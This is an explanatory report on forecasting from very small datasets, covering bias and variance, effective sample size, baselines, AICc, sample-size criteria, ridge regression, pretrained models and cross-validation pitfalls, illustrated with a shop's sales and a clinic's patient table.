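# Forecasting from a few dozen observations: bootstrapping, synthetic data and small-sample neural networks

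## What makes a few dozen observations hard to forecast from

Forecasting from a very small dataset means building a predictive model, a rule that estimates an unknown quantity from known ones, with roughly 20 to 100 observations. Such datasets are common because new businesses and products lack a long history, and economic upheaval can make older records a poor guide. *ShoTS Forecasting*, an article on short series in management research, adds the case of a researcher whose library subscribes to a database for only a fixed period. Machine-learning papers often use "small" for datasets of several thousand examples, which are much easier to forecast from.

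Very small datasets are commonly either time series or tables of cases. A time series is one quantity measured repeatedly in order, and the task is to extend it. A table of cases has one row per person or object, with some predictors and an outcome, and the task is to predict the outcome for a new row. Every section below uses the same two invented examples. In the first, a shop has three years of monthly sales figures, 36 in all, and its owner wants to forecast sales for the coming months. In the second, a clinic has a table of 40 patients with five predictors each, such as age and blood pressure, and a yes/no outcome, which was yes for 20 patients and no for the other 20.

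### Noise, bias and variance

The expected squared error of a forecast on new data has three components. Noise is variation that no model could predict from the available inputs, such as a burst water main that closes the shop for two days. Bias is the error of a model whose form is wrong on average, such as a flat line drawn through sales that peak every December. Variance is the error that comes from estimating the model on one particular sample: another 36 months from the same shop would have produced different estimates, and different forecasts. For a linear model with p parameters, fitted by least squares to n independent observations, the split is approximately

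expected squared error ≈ σ² + bias² + σ² × p/n

where σ² is the variance of the noise. More data leave σ² and the bias where they were. Only the last term shrinks as n grows, and with a few dozen observations it is still large. The approximation also flatters big models, because the true variance climbs well above σ² × p/n as p gets close to n.

Suppose the shop's sales have no trend and the noise is independent from month to month. The owner could forecast next year with the overall mean, which has one parameter and a variance of σ²/36, or with a separate average for each calendar month, which takes 12 parameters. Each monthly average rests on three observations, so its variance is σ²/3. Monthly averages remove the seasonal bias but add 11/36 of σ² in variance, so they forecast better only if the seasonal swings (the root-mean-square departure of the months from the overall mean) exceed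 about 0.55 noise standard deviations. Below that threshold, the owner would forecast better by ignoring the seasonal pattern, even if it is real. With thirty years of sales, the threshold would fall to about 0.17.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos make the same point in the section *Forecasting very short time series* of their forecasting textbook. They reject the popular minimum of 30 observations because the number needed depends on the noise and on how many parameters the model has. With short series, they write, using more than one or two parameters usually produces poor forecasts because of estimation error. Bias matters less at this size. In *Forecasting very long time series*, they say a wrong but simple model starts to show its flaws at around 200 observations. That figure is their judgement, not a measured threshold, and it clearly does not hold for a shop that takes half its revenue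 in December.

Overfitting is the most visible form of variance. The model fits the noise in its training data, so its errors are larger on new data than on the training data. A model with 36 free parameters can reproduce the shop's 36 months exactly and still forecast the 37th very badly.

### Dependent observations are worth less

The formula above assumes independent observations, but monthly sales are rarely independent. Good months tend to follow good months because customers, roadworks and the local economy carry over from one month to the next. The lag-one correlation, r, measures this dependence as the correlation between each observation and the one before it.

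Statisticians convert dependence into an effective sample size, which Stan's *Effective sample size*, a page in the manual of a statistics program, defines as the number of independent samples with the same estimation power as the dependent ones. For estimating a mean, R Documentation's *ESS* gives the general formula: n divided by 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations at all lags. If the correlation is r at one month, r² at two months, r³ at three and so on, that sum is r/(1−r), and the formula reduces to

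effective sample size ≈ n(1−r)/(1+r)

With 36 months and r = 0.6, this gives 36 × 0.4/1.6 = 9. The owner can estimate the shop's average level about as precisely as from nine independent months, and the standard error of the mean is twice what the usual formula gives.

Correlation affects trend estimates in the same way, with worse practical consequences. Kirchner (2001), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, a set of teaching notes on environmental data, reports that at correlations of about 0.6 and above, the true standard error of a fitted slope is more than twice the one that ordinary regression gives. Kirchner also simulated series of 100 points with no trend. At a correlation of 0.5, a test that should find a false trend 5% of the time found one in roughly 30% of the series. A shop owner who orders extra stock because three years of sales seem clearly to point upwards is exposed to this error.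 The error comes from correlation in the residuals, the part of the data that the model leaves unexplained. If the shop's correlation of 0.6 comes mostly from Christmas, a seasonal model removes much of it but needs more parameters.

The owner also has to estimate r from the same 36 months. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) gives the bias of the standard estimate as approximately −(1+4r)/n. For the shop that is about −0.09, so if the true r is 0.6, the estimate averages about 0.51, and the effective sample size looks like 12 months instead of 9. The paper's formula also gives a standard error of about 0.14, so estimates from 0.37 to 0.64 would not be unusual, and they imply effective sample sizes from 17 months down to 8. In the paper's simulations of series with 10 to 100 points, a Bayesian method had the least bias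 but the standard estimate varied least, so estimating the effective sample size also involves a trade-off between bias and variance.

Dependence can, however, make a forecast one month ahead better than it would be for independent data. With r = 0.6, last month's sales account for r², or 36%, of the variance in this month's. The benefit fades fast, since the correlation at twelve months is 0.6¹², or about 0.002.

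The clinic's patients are closer to independent, unless some are siblings or the same person appears twice. But there are only forty of them, so if they are a random sample from a larger population, the estimated share with a yes is 50% with a standard error of 8 percentage points, even before the model includes any predictors.

### Baselines, MASE and AUC

Because variance adds so much error in small samples, any model is first compared with a baseline, a forecast that estimates almost nothing from the data. For the shop, the usual baselines are the mean of all past months, the last value (the naive forecast) and the same month last year (the seasonal naive forecast). For a table of cases, Armstrong's *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001) recommends starting from the base rate, the typical frequency of the outcome, which for the clinic means giving every patient a 50% chance of a yes.

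Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by Schnaars of 98 annual series of consumer product sales, forecast up to five years ahead. The naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, was as accurate as any of the five other extrapolation methods. The choice of baseline also matters. In the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos forecast Australian beer production from 64 quarterly figures, a very small dataset by this report's definition. The seasonal naive forecast missed by 13.4 megalitres on average, the mean by 34.8 and the naive forecast by 57.4. The naive forecast did worst because the last observed quarter was a fourth quarter, when Australians drink the most beer, and it repeated that summer peak through the winter.

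Comparing errors across series with different units requires a measure without units. Percentage errors have no units, but they become very large when an actual value is near zero, as in a month when a shop closed for repairs. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. MASE is the forecast's average absolute error divided by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the training data, or of a seasonal naive forecast if the data are seasonal.

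Suppose the shop's sales differ from those of the same month a year earlier by 50 units on average, over the 24 months that have a year-earlier figure. If a model's forecasts for the next three months miss by 30, 60 and 45 units, its average error is 45 and its MASE is 45/50 = 0.9. Lower is better, and a value below 1 means the model's average error is smaller than the baseline's on the training data. The baseline itself can score well above 1 on the test data. In the textbook's example of the Dow Jones index, the naive forecast scores 3.32 over the next 42 days, because the denominator contains errors made one day ahead and the numerator contains errors made up to 42 days ahead. A model with a MASE of 2 would be a clear improvement there. It is therefore always safer to compare a model's MASE with the baseline's over the same test period.

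For yes/no outcomes the corresponding measure is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random yes case above a random no case, with ties counted as half. If a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three yes patients, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two no patients, the yes patient has the higher score in five of the six yes/no pairs (0.4 against 0.5 is the exception), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The base-rate forecast gives everybody the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The full clinic table has 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. If one yes patient drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 20 pairs change and the AUC falls by 0.05. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC and still give probabilities that are far too high for everyone.

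### Neural networks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers. The textbook section *Neural network models* describes the simplest useful kind. The inputs, such as last month's sales and sales a year ago, form the bottom layer. Each unit in the middle, or "hidden", layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a curve that flattens very large and very small values. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. The curve lets the network represent bends and interactions. Without the hidden layer, the network would be an ordinary linear regression. To train the network, an algorithm starts with random weights, compares the network's outputs with the observed outcomes, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a measure of error, typically the mean squared error. Because the starting weights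 are random, two training runs on the same data produce different networks with different forecasts, so the usual practice is to train several and average their forecasts.

The weights (counting the constants) are parameters in the sense of the variance formula, and they add up quickly. Faraway and Chatfield fitted monthly data with a network that had two inputs (the values one month and twelve months back), two hidden units and one output, and even this small network has nine weights. Only 24 of the shop's 36 months have a value twelve months back, so the same network would have 24 examples from which to learn nine weights. A clinic network with five inputs and three hidden units has 22 weights for 40 patients. Such networks can still be usable because regularisation, meaning any method that pulls a model towards simpler answers, constrains the weights. But small samples cause them particular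 problems, which a later section describes.

### Where information can come from

A forecast can draw only on the observations, on assumptions, or on data from elsewhere. Most techniques for very small datasets are easier to judge once it is clear which of these they use.

The bootstrap samples the observed data with replacement to create new datasets, which show how much results vary from sample to sample. Bagging fits a model to each of those datasets and averages the predictions, which can stabilize a model that changes a lot when its training data changes slightly. Neither method adds information beyond what the 40 patients provide. Copying the clinic table 25 times and treating it as 1,000 patients would give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the share of yes outcomes, but the true standard error would still be 8 points.

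Regularisation relies on an assumption. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes two versions from econometrics. One assumes that most coefficients are zero or close to it, and the other pulls all of them towards values the forecaster chose beforehand. Either can make up for a good deal of missing data if it is roughly true, but a false assumption adds bias, and a few dozen observations will seldom be enough to reveal the mistake.

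Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of real observations or with generated ones. Altered copies rely on an assumption about which changes are harmless. Scaling the shop's whole history up by 5% assumes that a slightly larger shop would have the same seasonal pattern, which is plausible. Shuffling the months assumes that their order does not matter, which is wrong for a seasonal business.

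Synthetic data, which are drawn from a generator instead of measured in the world, are the hardest to classify because what they add depends on what the generator was built from. A generator fitted to the 40 patients reflects only their data and the assumptions built into its form, for instance that blood pressure follows a bell curve. Ten thousand rows from it carry no more evidence about which predictors matter than the 40 patients do. A generator built on another hospital's records does bring in data from elsewhere.

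Pretrained models are networks trained beforehand on many other datasets, and they rely mostly on that data. In zero-shot use, the network takes the shop's 36 months as input and produces a forecast without any change to its weights. This avoids the variance of fitting a network to 36 points, and the gain can be large. Chen and Wang compared models on 97 public forecasting tasks, using a scale where seasonal naive scores 1 and lower is better. The best pretrained model scored 0.485, against 0.816 for the best of the statistical and neural baselines they list. Those tasks were not chosen for being short, and Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, warns that the models' training data often includes public test series, which would inflate such scores.

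Using borrowed data also assumes that the new series resembles the old ones. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* reports that a model's zero-shot skill is closely tied to the domains it was trained on. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) found that simple linear baselines consistently beat the pretrained models on records from cloud computing systems, though these datasets are not small. Some pretrained models are trained on simulated data, which reflect the assumptions of whoever built the simulator.

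## How large a model the data can support

With 36 months or 40 patients, each extra parameter adds at least 2.5% of the noise variance to the expected squared error. Before choosing a type of model, the forecaster therefore has to decide how many parameters the data can support. For a time series, forecasters usually start by counting the observations.

### Minimum counts for seasonal series

Ordinary least squares needs more observations than parameters. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, worked out what this implies for three common types of seasonal model. The regression model has a trend line and a separate effect for each month or quarter. Exponential smoothing updates its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern with each new observation. ARIMA predicts a value from recent values and recent forecast errors,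 often after differencing, which means it models changes instead of levels. The counts below are for a common version of each, with m seasons in a year.

| Model | What the data must pay for | Total | Minimum, monthly | Minimum, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with trend and seasonal effects | constant, slope, m−1 seasonal effects | m+1 | 14 | 6 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and seasonality | starting level, starting trend, m−1 starting seasonal effects, 3 updating rates | m+4 | 17 | 9 |
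| Seasonal ARIMA with two coefficients | 2 coefficients, m+1 observations lost to differencing | m+3 | 16 | 8 |

The shop's 36 months meet all of these minimums, but that only guarantees that the software can produce an answer. Suppose the owner had 14 months of sales, with independent noise of variance σ², and fitted the regression. The forecast for month 15, a March, would be the only earlier March plus a year's growth, estimated from the two calendar months that appear twice. The March figure and the growth estimate each have variance σ², and the noise in month 15 adds another σ², so the expected squared error is 3σ². If sales have no trend, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last March, would give 2σ². With all 36 months, the regression's error falls to 1.5σ², which is better than seasonal naive, but 0.5σ² of it is still estimation error. A later section describes a simulation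 with 24 observations in which even a correctly specified model forecasts less accurately than seasonal naive.

de Alba and Mendoza, in *Bayesian Forecasting Methods for Short Time Series*, give a real case. They forecast the 1978 total of household electricity use in Iowa City, and made a new forecast after each month of that year. When they trained an ARIMA model on 1976 and 1977, its forecasts missed by 7.98% on average, and ranged from 4,928 to 7,275 against an actual total of 6,118. A much simpler model missed by 1.03%. It estimates the share of the annual total that has usually accumulated by a given month, then divides the year-to-date figure by that share. With seven years of training data the order reversed: ARIMA missed by 0.53% and the simple model by 1.16%. This is one series and one test year, but the pattern is what variance and bias would predict. ARIMA improved fifteenfold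 with more data, and the simple model did not improve at all. de Alba and Mendoza call the simple model Bayesian, but they gave it no prior information about the parameters, so its advantage came from the assumption that the seasonal shares stay stable from year to year.

Short series also make seasonality look stronger than it is, as Dan Williams pointed out in a companion article to Hyndman and Kostenko's in Foresight (2007). If the shop's true seasonal swing is 0.5 noise standard deviations, its monthly averages will show a swing of about 0.75, and a shop with no seasonality at all would show a swing of about 0.55. The owner can correct for this by shrinkage, multiplying each month's departure from the overall mean by a factor between 0 and 1. For the shop with a true swing of 0.5, the best factor is 0.45, which leaves an error of 0.14σ² in the estimated seasonal pattern, compared with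 0.31σ² for the raw monthly averages and 0.25σ² for ignoring the season. The owner would have to estimate the factor from the same 36 months, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller.

Another option is to describe the season with fewer parameters. One sine wave and one cosine wave together trace a smooth yearly cycle with two parameters instead of 11. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, recommends such Fourier terms when the number of seasons is large relative to the sample. A smooth cycle would suit an ice cream shop, but it would spread another shop's sharp December peak across November and January.

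### Rules of thumb and automatic selection

Software manuals and textbooks often give a single number. SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure* gives a minimum of 30 observations. *Time Series Analysis for Physiological and Endocrinological Data* (Reed, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that many common methods require more than 50, plus more than two seasonal cycles, but describes this as an oversimplification. It counts three parameters in a model that predicts each value from the one before (a coefficient, a constant and the noise variance), so the absolute minimum is four observations, though a forecast from so few would not be reliable. Error in the estimates falls with the square root of the sample size, so the shop's owner would need 12 years of sales to halve it.

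Hyndman rejects such rules and tested a procedure that chooses the number of parameters from the data. He ran an automatic ARIMA routine on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, a well-known forecasting contest. The routine chose no parameters for 32 series, one for 95, two for 15 and three for 2. A later version of the exercise, in *Forecasting very short time series*, has 54 series with no parameters and 73 with one. In both versions, 127 of the 144 series had at most one parameter.

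The exercise records which models are selected by a criterion that penalises parameters heavily at this sample size. It does not measure forecast accuracy, so its usefulness depends on how good the criterion is.

### AICc

The usual way to compare models is to hold back some data and forecast it, but a series of 20 observations has little to spare. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates out-of-sample performance from the training data alone. For a model with normally distributed errors it is, up to a constant,

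AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the noise variance. Lower is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with each parameter. AIC rests on an approximation for large samples, and in small ones it favours models that are too big. Hurvich and Tsai proposed a corrected version, AICc, in 1989. Soch's *Definition* (2022), an entry in an online collection of statistical proofs, gives it as

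AICc = AIC + 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1)

The correction grows rapidly as k approaches n. The table shows the full penalty at n = 20 and how much a larger model must reduce the RSS to beat a model with two parameters (a constant and the noise variance). The last column gives the average reduction from adding predictors that are pure noise.

| Parameters | AIC penalty | AICc penalty | RSS cut needed, AIC | RSS cut needed, AICc | RSS cut from useless predictors |
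|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.7 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 10 | 14.3 | 26% | 38% | 16% |
| 10 | 20 | 44.4 | 55% | 86% | 42% |

AIC will select a model with eight useless predictors if it fits only slightly better than would be expected by chance. This mistake is more likely when the forecaster compares many models, because one of them is likely to fit well by chance.

DelSole and Tippett (2021), in *Correcting the corrected AIC*, compared AIC and AICc in two tests, each with 10,000 simulated datasets. In the first test, each dataset had 10 observations, the true model had three coefficients, and the candidates had up to seven. Minimising AIC gave a model that was too large in 67% of the datasets, against 3% for AICc. In the second, each dataset was a series of 23 observations in which every value depended on the previous two. Minimising AICc gave the correct number of lags in 88% of the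 series, against 24% for AIC. In 43% of the series, minimising AIC gave the largest candidate model, with 19 lags. The signals in both tests were very strong compared with the noise, so the correct model was easy to recognise. With the weak signals typical of sales data, AICc would more often lead to a model that is too small.

DelSole and Tippett also found a flaw in AICc. Its derivation assumes that new cases have the same predictor values as the training cases, which is true for a trend line or month effects but not for most other predictors. When the values differ, AICc still understates the prediction error, and by more for bigger models. For models that predict a series from its own past, nobody has derived the exact criterion for small samples.

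In the shop, AICc can err in the other direction. Twelve monthly averages plus the noise variance make k = 13, with a penalty of 42.5 at n = 36, against 4.4 for the overall mean. The monthly averages have the lower AICc only if they cut the RSS by 65%, which requires a seasonal swing of about one noise standard deviation. The previous section put the break-even point for squared error at 0.55. The AICc threshold is higher because AICc also penalises overconfidence, and a model with 12 averages fits 36 months so closely that its residuals understate the noise. An owner who needs only a point forecast could reasonably accept a seasonal pattern that AICc rejects, preferably a shrunken one. AICc values are also comparable only between models fitted to the same numbers, so they cannot be used to choose between modelling sales and modelling month-to-month changes in sales.

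### How many patients per predictor

Medical statisticians have gone furthest in replacing rules of thumb for tables of cases with calculations. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) sets sample-size criteria for models with yes/no outcomes. The standard model is logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors to get the log-odds of a yes and converts the result to a probability.

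Their first criterion limits overfitting through the shrinkage factor S, the number by which the fitted weights need to be multiplied to be right on average for new patients. An S of 0.9 means that the weights are about 10% too large. The derivation starts from LR, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood over the base-rate forecast. Useless predictors raise LR by about one each, so roughly p/LR of the apparent signal is noise, and S ≈ 1 − p/LR. Cox and Snell's R², a measure of explained variation for such models, equals 1 − exp(−LR/n). The apparent R² in the training data is about R²/S, where R² is the value the model would have in new data. Putting these together gives

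n = p / ((S−1) ln(1 − R²/S))

For the clinic, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.3 (an AUC of roughly 0.82) give a denominator of 0.0405, so five predictors need 124 patients. Forty patients support 1.6 parameters, which in practice means one predictor. If the clinic used all five anyway, S would be about 0.75, and the high predicted risks would be much too high and the low ones much too low.

An R² of 0.3 is also an optimistic guess. With 20 yes and 20 no outcomes, the maximum possible R² is 0.75, and Riley and colleagues suggest assuming 15% of the maximum when nothing better is known. That gives an R² of 0.11, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.7. Five predictors would then need 375 patients, and 40 patients would be too few for even one.

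The other criteria can require even more patients. Limiting the gap between the apparent and the true R² takes 110 patients here. Estimating the overall share of yes outcomes to within 5 percentage points takes 385 when the share is near 50%, which is almost ten times as many as the clinic has, whatever model it chooses.

The p in the formula counts every candidate parameter, so a blood type variable with four categories adds three to p. If the clinic recorded 12 measurements and kept the five that seemed most related to the outcome, p is still 12, and the clinic needs 296 patients at R² = 0.3.

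An older yardstick is events per variable, which is the number of cases in the smaller outcome group divided by the number of candidate predictors. The clinic has 20/5 = 4, and a long-standing rule of thumb is 10. In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) compared how much data different methods need. They enlarged three patient cohorts by replication, generated outcomes from several underlying models, and trained each method on increasingly large samples. The AUC of logistic regression levelled off at about 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests (averages of many decision trees), support vector machines and neural networks still overfitted markedly at more than 200. For the clinic's five predictors, 200 events per variable would mean about 2,000 patients. The simulation predates pretrained networks for tables, so its results apply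 only to models that learn everything from the data at hand.

### Ridge regression as the default for tables

A clinic that cannot collect more patients can still limit how freely the weights vary. Ridge, or L2, regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective:

minimise −(log-likelihood) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The penalty leaves out the constant, and the forecaster first rescales the predictors, because otherwise the penalty on blood pressure would depend on its units. With λ = 0 this is ordinary logistic regression. As λ grows, all weights shrink towards zero and the forecast approaches the base rate. The effect on model size is easiest to see in the linear version, which adds the penalty to the sum of squared errors. If the predictors are uncorrelated and scaled to a variance of 1, each weight shrinks by the factor n/(n+λ). At n = 40 and λ = 40 that is one half, so five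 predictors add as much flexibility as 2.5 unpenalised ones. With few patients, some combination of predictors may separate every yes from every no. Ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution, but ridge does.

The hard part is choosing λ. The usual method, cross-validation, splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, repeats this for each part, and keeps the λ with the lowest average error. With 40 patients in three parts, each training set has about 27 patients and each test part about 13, which is too few to tell neighbouring values of λ apart. *Squeezing Lemons with Hammers* (Knauer and Rodner, 2024) cites three earlier studies of this problem. The choice of λ becomes less certain as the number of cases or events per variable falls, so tuning can make an individual model worse. Even with a penalty, then, the model still needs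 the number of patients that Riley and colleagues call for. To limit the problem, Knauer and Rodner tried only four values of λ, and they published the best value for each of their datasets so that others can start from those of similar data. The clinic could sensibly pick two or three predictors from medical knowledge, without looking at the outcomes, and prefer the stronger penalty when two values of λ score about the same.

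### How logistic regression compares with larger models

Knauer and Rodner compared ridge logistic regression with four much more complex methods on 44 datasets with yes/no outcomes. The datasets had 32 to 500 cases, with a median of 204. Two of the methods, AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon, are automated machine-learning systems that try many models and combine the best. The other two, TabPFN and HyperFast, are pretrained networks. Each method had an hour of computing time per training run and was scored by its average AUC over three test parts. *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) turned the same collection into a public benchmark.

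Logistic regression matched or beat the best of its four competitors on 16% of the datasets. It came within 1% on 34%, within 2% on 48% and within 3% on 55%. On the remaining 45%, at least one larger model was ahead by more than 3%, which could matter to a clinic. But the comparison favours the competitors, because it uses whichever of the four scored best on the same test data. With a few dozen test cases, a 3% difference in AUC could also easily arise by chance, as the next section shows.

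Compared individually with logistic regression across the 44 datasets, AutoPrognosis and TabPFN ranked significantly higher, but AutoGluon and HyperFast did not. TabPFN had an unfair advantage because its developers had used 45% of these datasets while designing the simulated data it trains on. When Knauer and colleagues removed the overlapping datasets, too few remained to show a significant difference between any of the methods. On a dataset about back pain, AutoPrognosis performed worse than logistic regression even though logistic regression was among the models it could choose, probably because its search had overfitted.

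Neither sample size nor events per variable predicted well when the larger models would win. The correlation between events per variable and their advantage ranged from −0.20 to −0.36, so they did slightly better where events were scarce. Van der Ploeg and colleagues' results would suggest the opposite. The difference is probably because all four larger models use information from other datasets, real or simulated. AutoPrognosis and AutoGluon did relatively better on harder problems, where the two classes overlap in complicated ways. For the pretrained networks, the distribution of the predictors mattered most, possibly because some datasets resembled their training data more than others.

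Most of the benchmark's datasets are several times larger than a table of 40 patients, and none has missing values, which clinic records nearly always have. The benchmark dates from 2024 and tested version 0.1.9 of TabPFN, from the first generation. The newer pretrained models covered in a later section could well beat logistic regression more often. Knauer and Rodner advise fitting logistic regression first and moving on only if its performance is insufficient. This takes a few seconds of computing and gives the clinic a score to judge any newer model against.

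## Measuring accuracy when there is almost nothing to test on

Suppose the clinic's model predicts the outcome correctly for 32 of 40 patients who were not in its training data. Its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 65% to 90%, so it could be wrong about one patient in ten or one in three. The AUC is just as uncertain. For an AUC of 0.80 measured on 20 patients with the outcome and 20 without, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.07 and a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 0.94.

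Comparisons between models are also unreliable. Suppose another model gets 29 of the same 40 patients right. If only one of the two models is right for seven of the patients, and the better model is right for five of those, seven flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. Testing both models on the same patients cancels some of the noise in the difference between their AUCs, but even if the AUCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, so a gap of 0.03 could easily be chance.

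Because of this noise, the clinic should decide how to test models before fitting any. If it tried ten models that were no better than a coin flip and whose errors were independent, the best would still get about 62% of the 40 patients right on average. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines on brain scans of a person looking at faces or places, after swapping the labels in every other session so that no method should beat 50%. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With only four, one pipeline reached 71%, and an analyst who chose the pipeline after seeing the scores would have reported a false discovery.

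The clinic should therefore write down in advance the accuracy measure, the baseline, how it will split the data, every model and setting it will try, and how large an improvement would change what its doctors do. It should also record in advance any decision to drop an unusual patient or month.

### Cross-validation for tables

The simplest test holds some patients back. If the clinic trains on 30 patients, tests on the other 10 and gets 8 right, the 95% interval is 49% to 94%, and the model has lost a quarter of its training data. Cross-validation, which the previous section used to choose a penalty, produces a test prediction for all 40 patients. In the five-fold version, the clinic

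1. deals the patients at random into five parts of eight, each with four yes and four no outcomes;
2. trains the model on four of the parts (32 patients) and predicts the eight patients in the remaining part;
3. repeats this until every part has been the test part once;
4. scores the predictions, and fits the model it will actually use on all 40.

The score comes from models trained on 32 patients, so it slightly understates how well a model trained on all 40 can do. Using more parts narrows that gap but makes each part's score coarser. A test part with four yes and four no patients has 16 yes-no pairs, so its AUC moves in steps of about 0.06. With ten parts, each has only four pairs, and the steps are 0.25.

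Leave-one-out cross-validation trains 40 models on 39 patients each. A single patient has no AUC, so the clinic would have to pool the 40 predictions before scoring them, which biases the result. For example, a model might simply forecast the base rate in its training data. When the clinic leaves out a yes patient, the training data has 19 yes and 20 no outcomes, so the forecast is 48.7%. When it leaves out a no patient, the forecast is 51.3%. Every yes patient gets a lower score than every no patient, so the AUC is 0, although a forecast that ignores the patient should get 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) reports that random forests and nearest-neighbour models are affected too, with AUCs consistently below 0.5. The clinic can avoid the problem by putting equal numbers of yes and no patients in every part, or by leaving out one yes and one no patient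 together. The second method takes 400 fits here, which take only seconds with logistic regression.

Repeated cross-validation reshuffles the patients, runs the whole procedure again, and averages the results. This averages out the effect of how the patients were split, but not the effect of having only these 40 patients. Varoquaux recommends 50 random splits, each holding out 20% of the data, over leave-one-out because the error bars are slightly smaller, but adds that this won't solve the problem of large error bars.

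A confidence interval based on the spread between the parts tends to be too narrow. Suppose the five parts have 6, 6, 7, 6 and 7 correct predictions out of 8. The standard deviation of the five accuracies, divided by √5, gives a 95% interval from 74% to 86%, which is half as wide as the interval calculated from 32 out of 40. The formula assumes five independent results, but any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked intervals of this kind on about 1,800 datasets, using half of each dataset to establish the true AUC. The nominal 95% intervals contained it only 55% of the time. Leaving out the division by √5 raised the coverage to about 87%. For the clinic, it would give 67% to 93%, close to the interval calculated from 32 out of 40. Roth's datasets all had at least 100 rows, and most had far more.

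Tests for whether one model beats another have the same fault. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of 210 studies from high-impact journals used tests that treat the parts as independent. Zeng and colleagues then trained the same algorithm on two copies of a dataset, after scrambling an equal share of the labels in each so that neither model could be better. The most common tests should have found a difference 5% of the time, but they found one 19% of the time with a single round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% with 30 rounds, because they counted each extra round as new evidence. Their remedy, the SHARP test, splits the data in half repeatedly, which would leave the clinic at most 20 patients to train on.

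If the clinic uses cross-validation to choose the penalty λ, it should not report the winning setting's error as the model's accuracy, as *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* warns. The lowest of several noisy errors is usually low partly by luck. Nested cross-validation separates choosing λ from measuring error. For each of the five outer parts, the clinic runs five-fold cross-validation on the 32 training patients for every λ, picks the best λ, refits the model on all 32, and then predicts the eight outer patients. With four values of λ, this takes 100 inner fits and five refits. The result measures the whole procedure, including the choice of λ, which may well differ between outer parts. To get the model it will use, the clinic repeats the selection and refit on all 40 patients.

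Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, simulated cross-validation with and without nesting. They generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases with 50 predictors that were pure noise, so the true accuracy was 50%. When they selected predictors and tuned the model on all the data before cross-validating, the estimated accuracy was well above 50%, especially in small samples, and remained above 50% at 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation and a plain train/test split both gave about 50% at every sample size.

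Most of the excess came from selecting predictors on all the data. When Vabalas and colleagues moved only the tuning outside the loop, logistic regression scored significantly above 50% at just one sample size, but the more flexible support vector machine did so at 56% of the sample sizes. These simulations relied heavily on selection, since they cut 50 predictors to 10. If the clinic fixes its predictors and its λ beforehand, ordinary cross-validation is enough. If it has to tune, the nested design is practical even at this size. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (Barkov, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2025) used five outer and five inner parts on sets of 30 to 460 soil samples. Bootstrap optimism correction, which a later section covers, estimates accuracy without holding any patients out.

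### Rolling-origin evaluation for time series

Splitting the months at random does not work for the shop. If month 20 is in the test part and months 19 and 21 are in the training data, the model is filling a gap, which is easier than forecasting. Rolling-origin evaluation keeps the months in order. The owner fits the model to the first 24 months and forecasts month 25, then refits it to the first 25 and forecasts month 26, and so on to the last month. At each step, the owner has to repeat every choice that depends on the data, including the number of parameters, using only the months up to that point.

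The number of test forecasts is 36 − T − h + 1, where T is the length of the first training set and h is the forecast horizon in months.

| Months in first training set | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 22 | 19 | 13 |
| 18 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| 24 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Starting at 12 months gives the most forecasts, but only baselines can run on so little data, since the seasonal models in the previous section need at least 14 to 17 months. Starting at 24 months gives a model two observations of each calendar month, but an owner planning a year ahead can then test the twelfth-month forecast only once.

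Even the 12 one-month forecasts are weak evidence. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error of the average absolute error is 22% of its value, so a measured MASE of 0.9 could easily be 0.7 or 1.1. Beating the seasonal naive forecast in nine of the 12 months could also be luck, because 12 coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. That chance falls below 5% only at ten out of 12. The 12 forecasts also include only one December. Ten forecasts for three months ahead carry roughly as much information as three or four independent ones, because their errors are correlated. For example, the forecasts made in months 24 and 25 both miss whatever happens in months 26 and 27.

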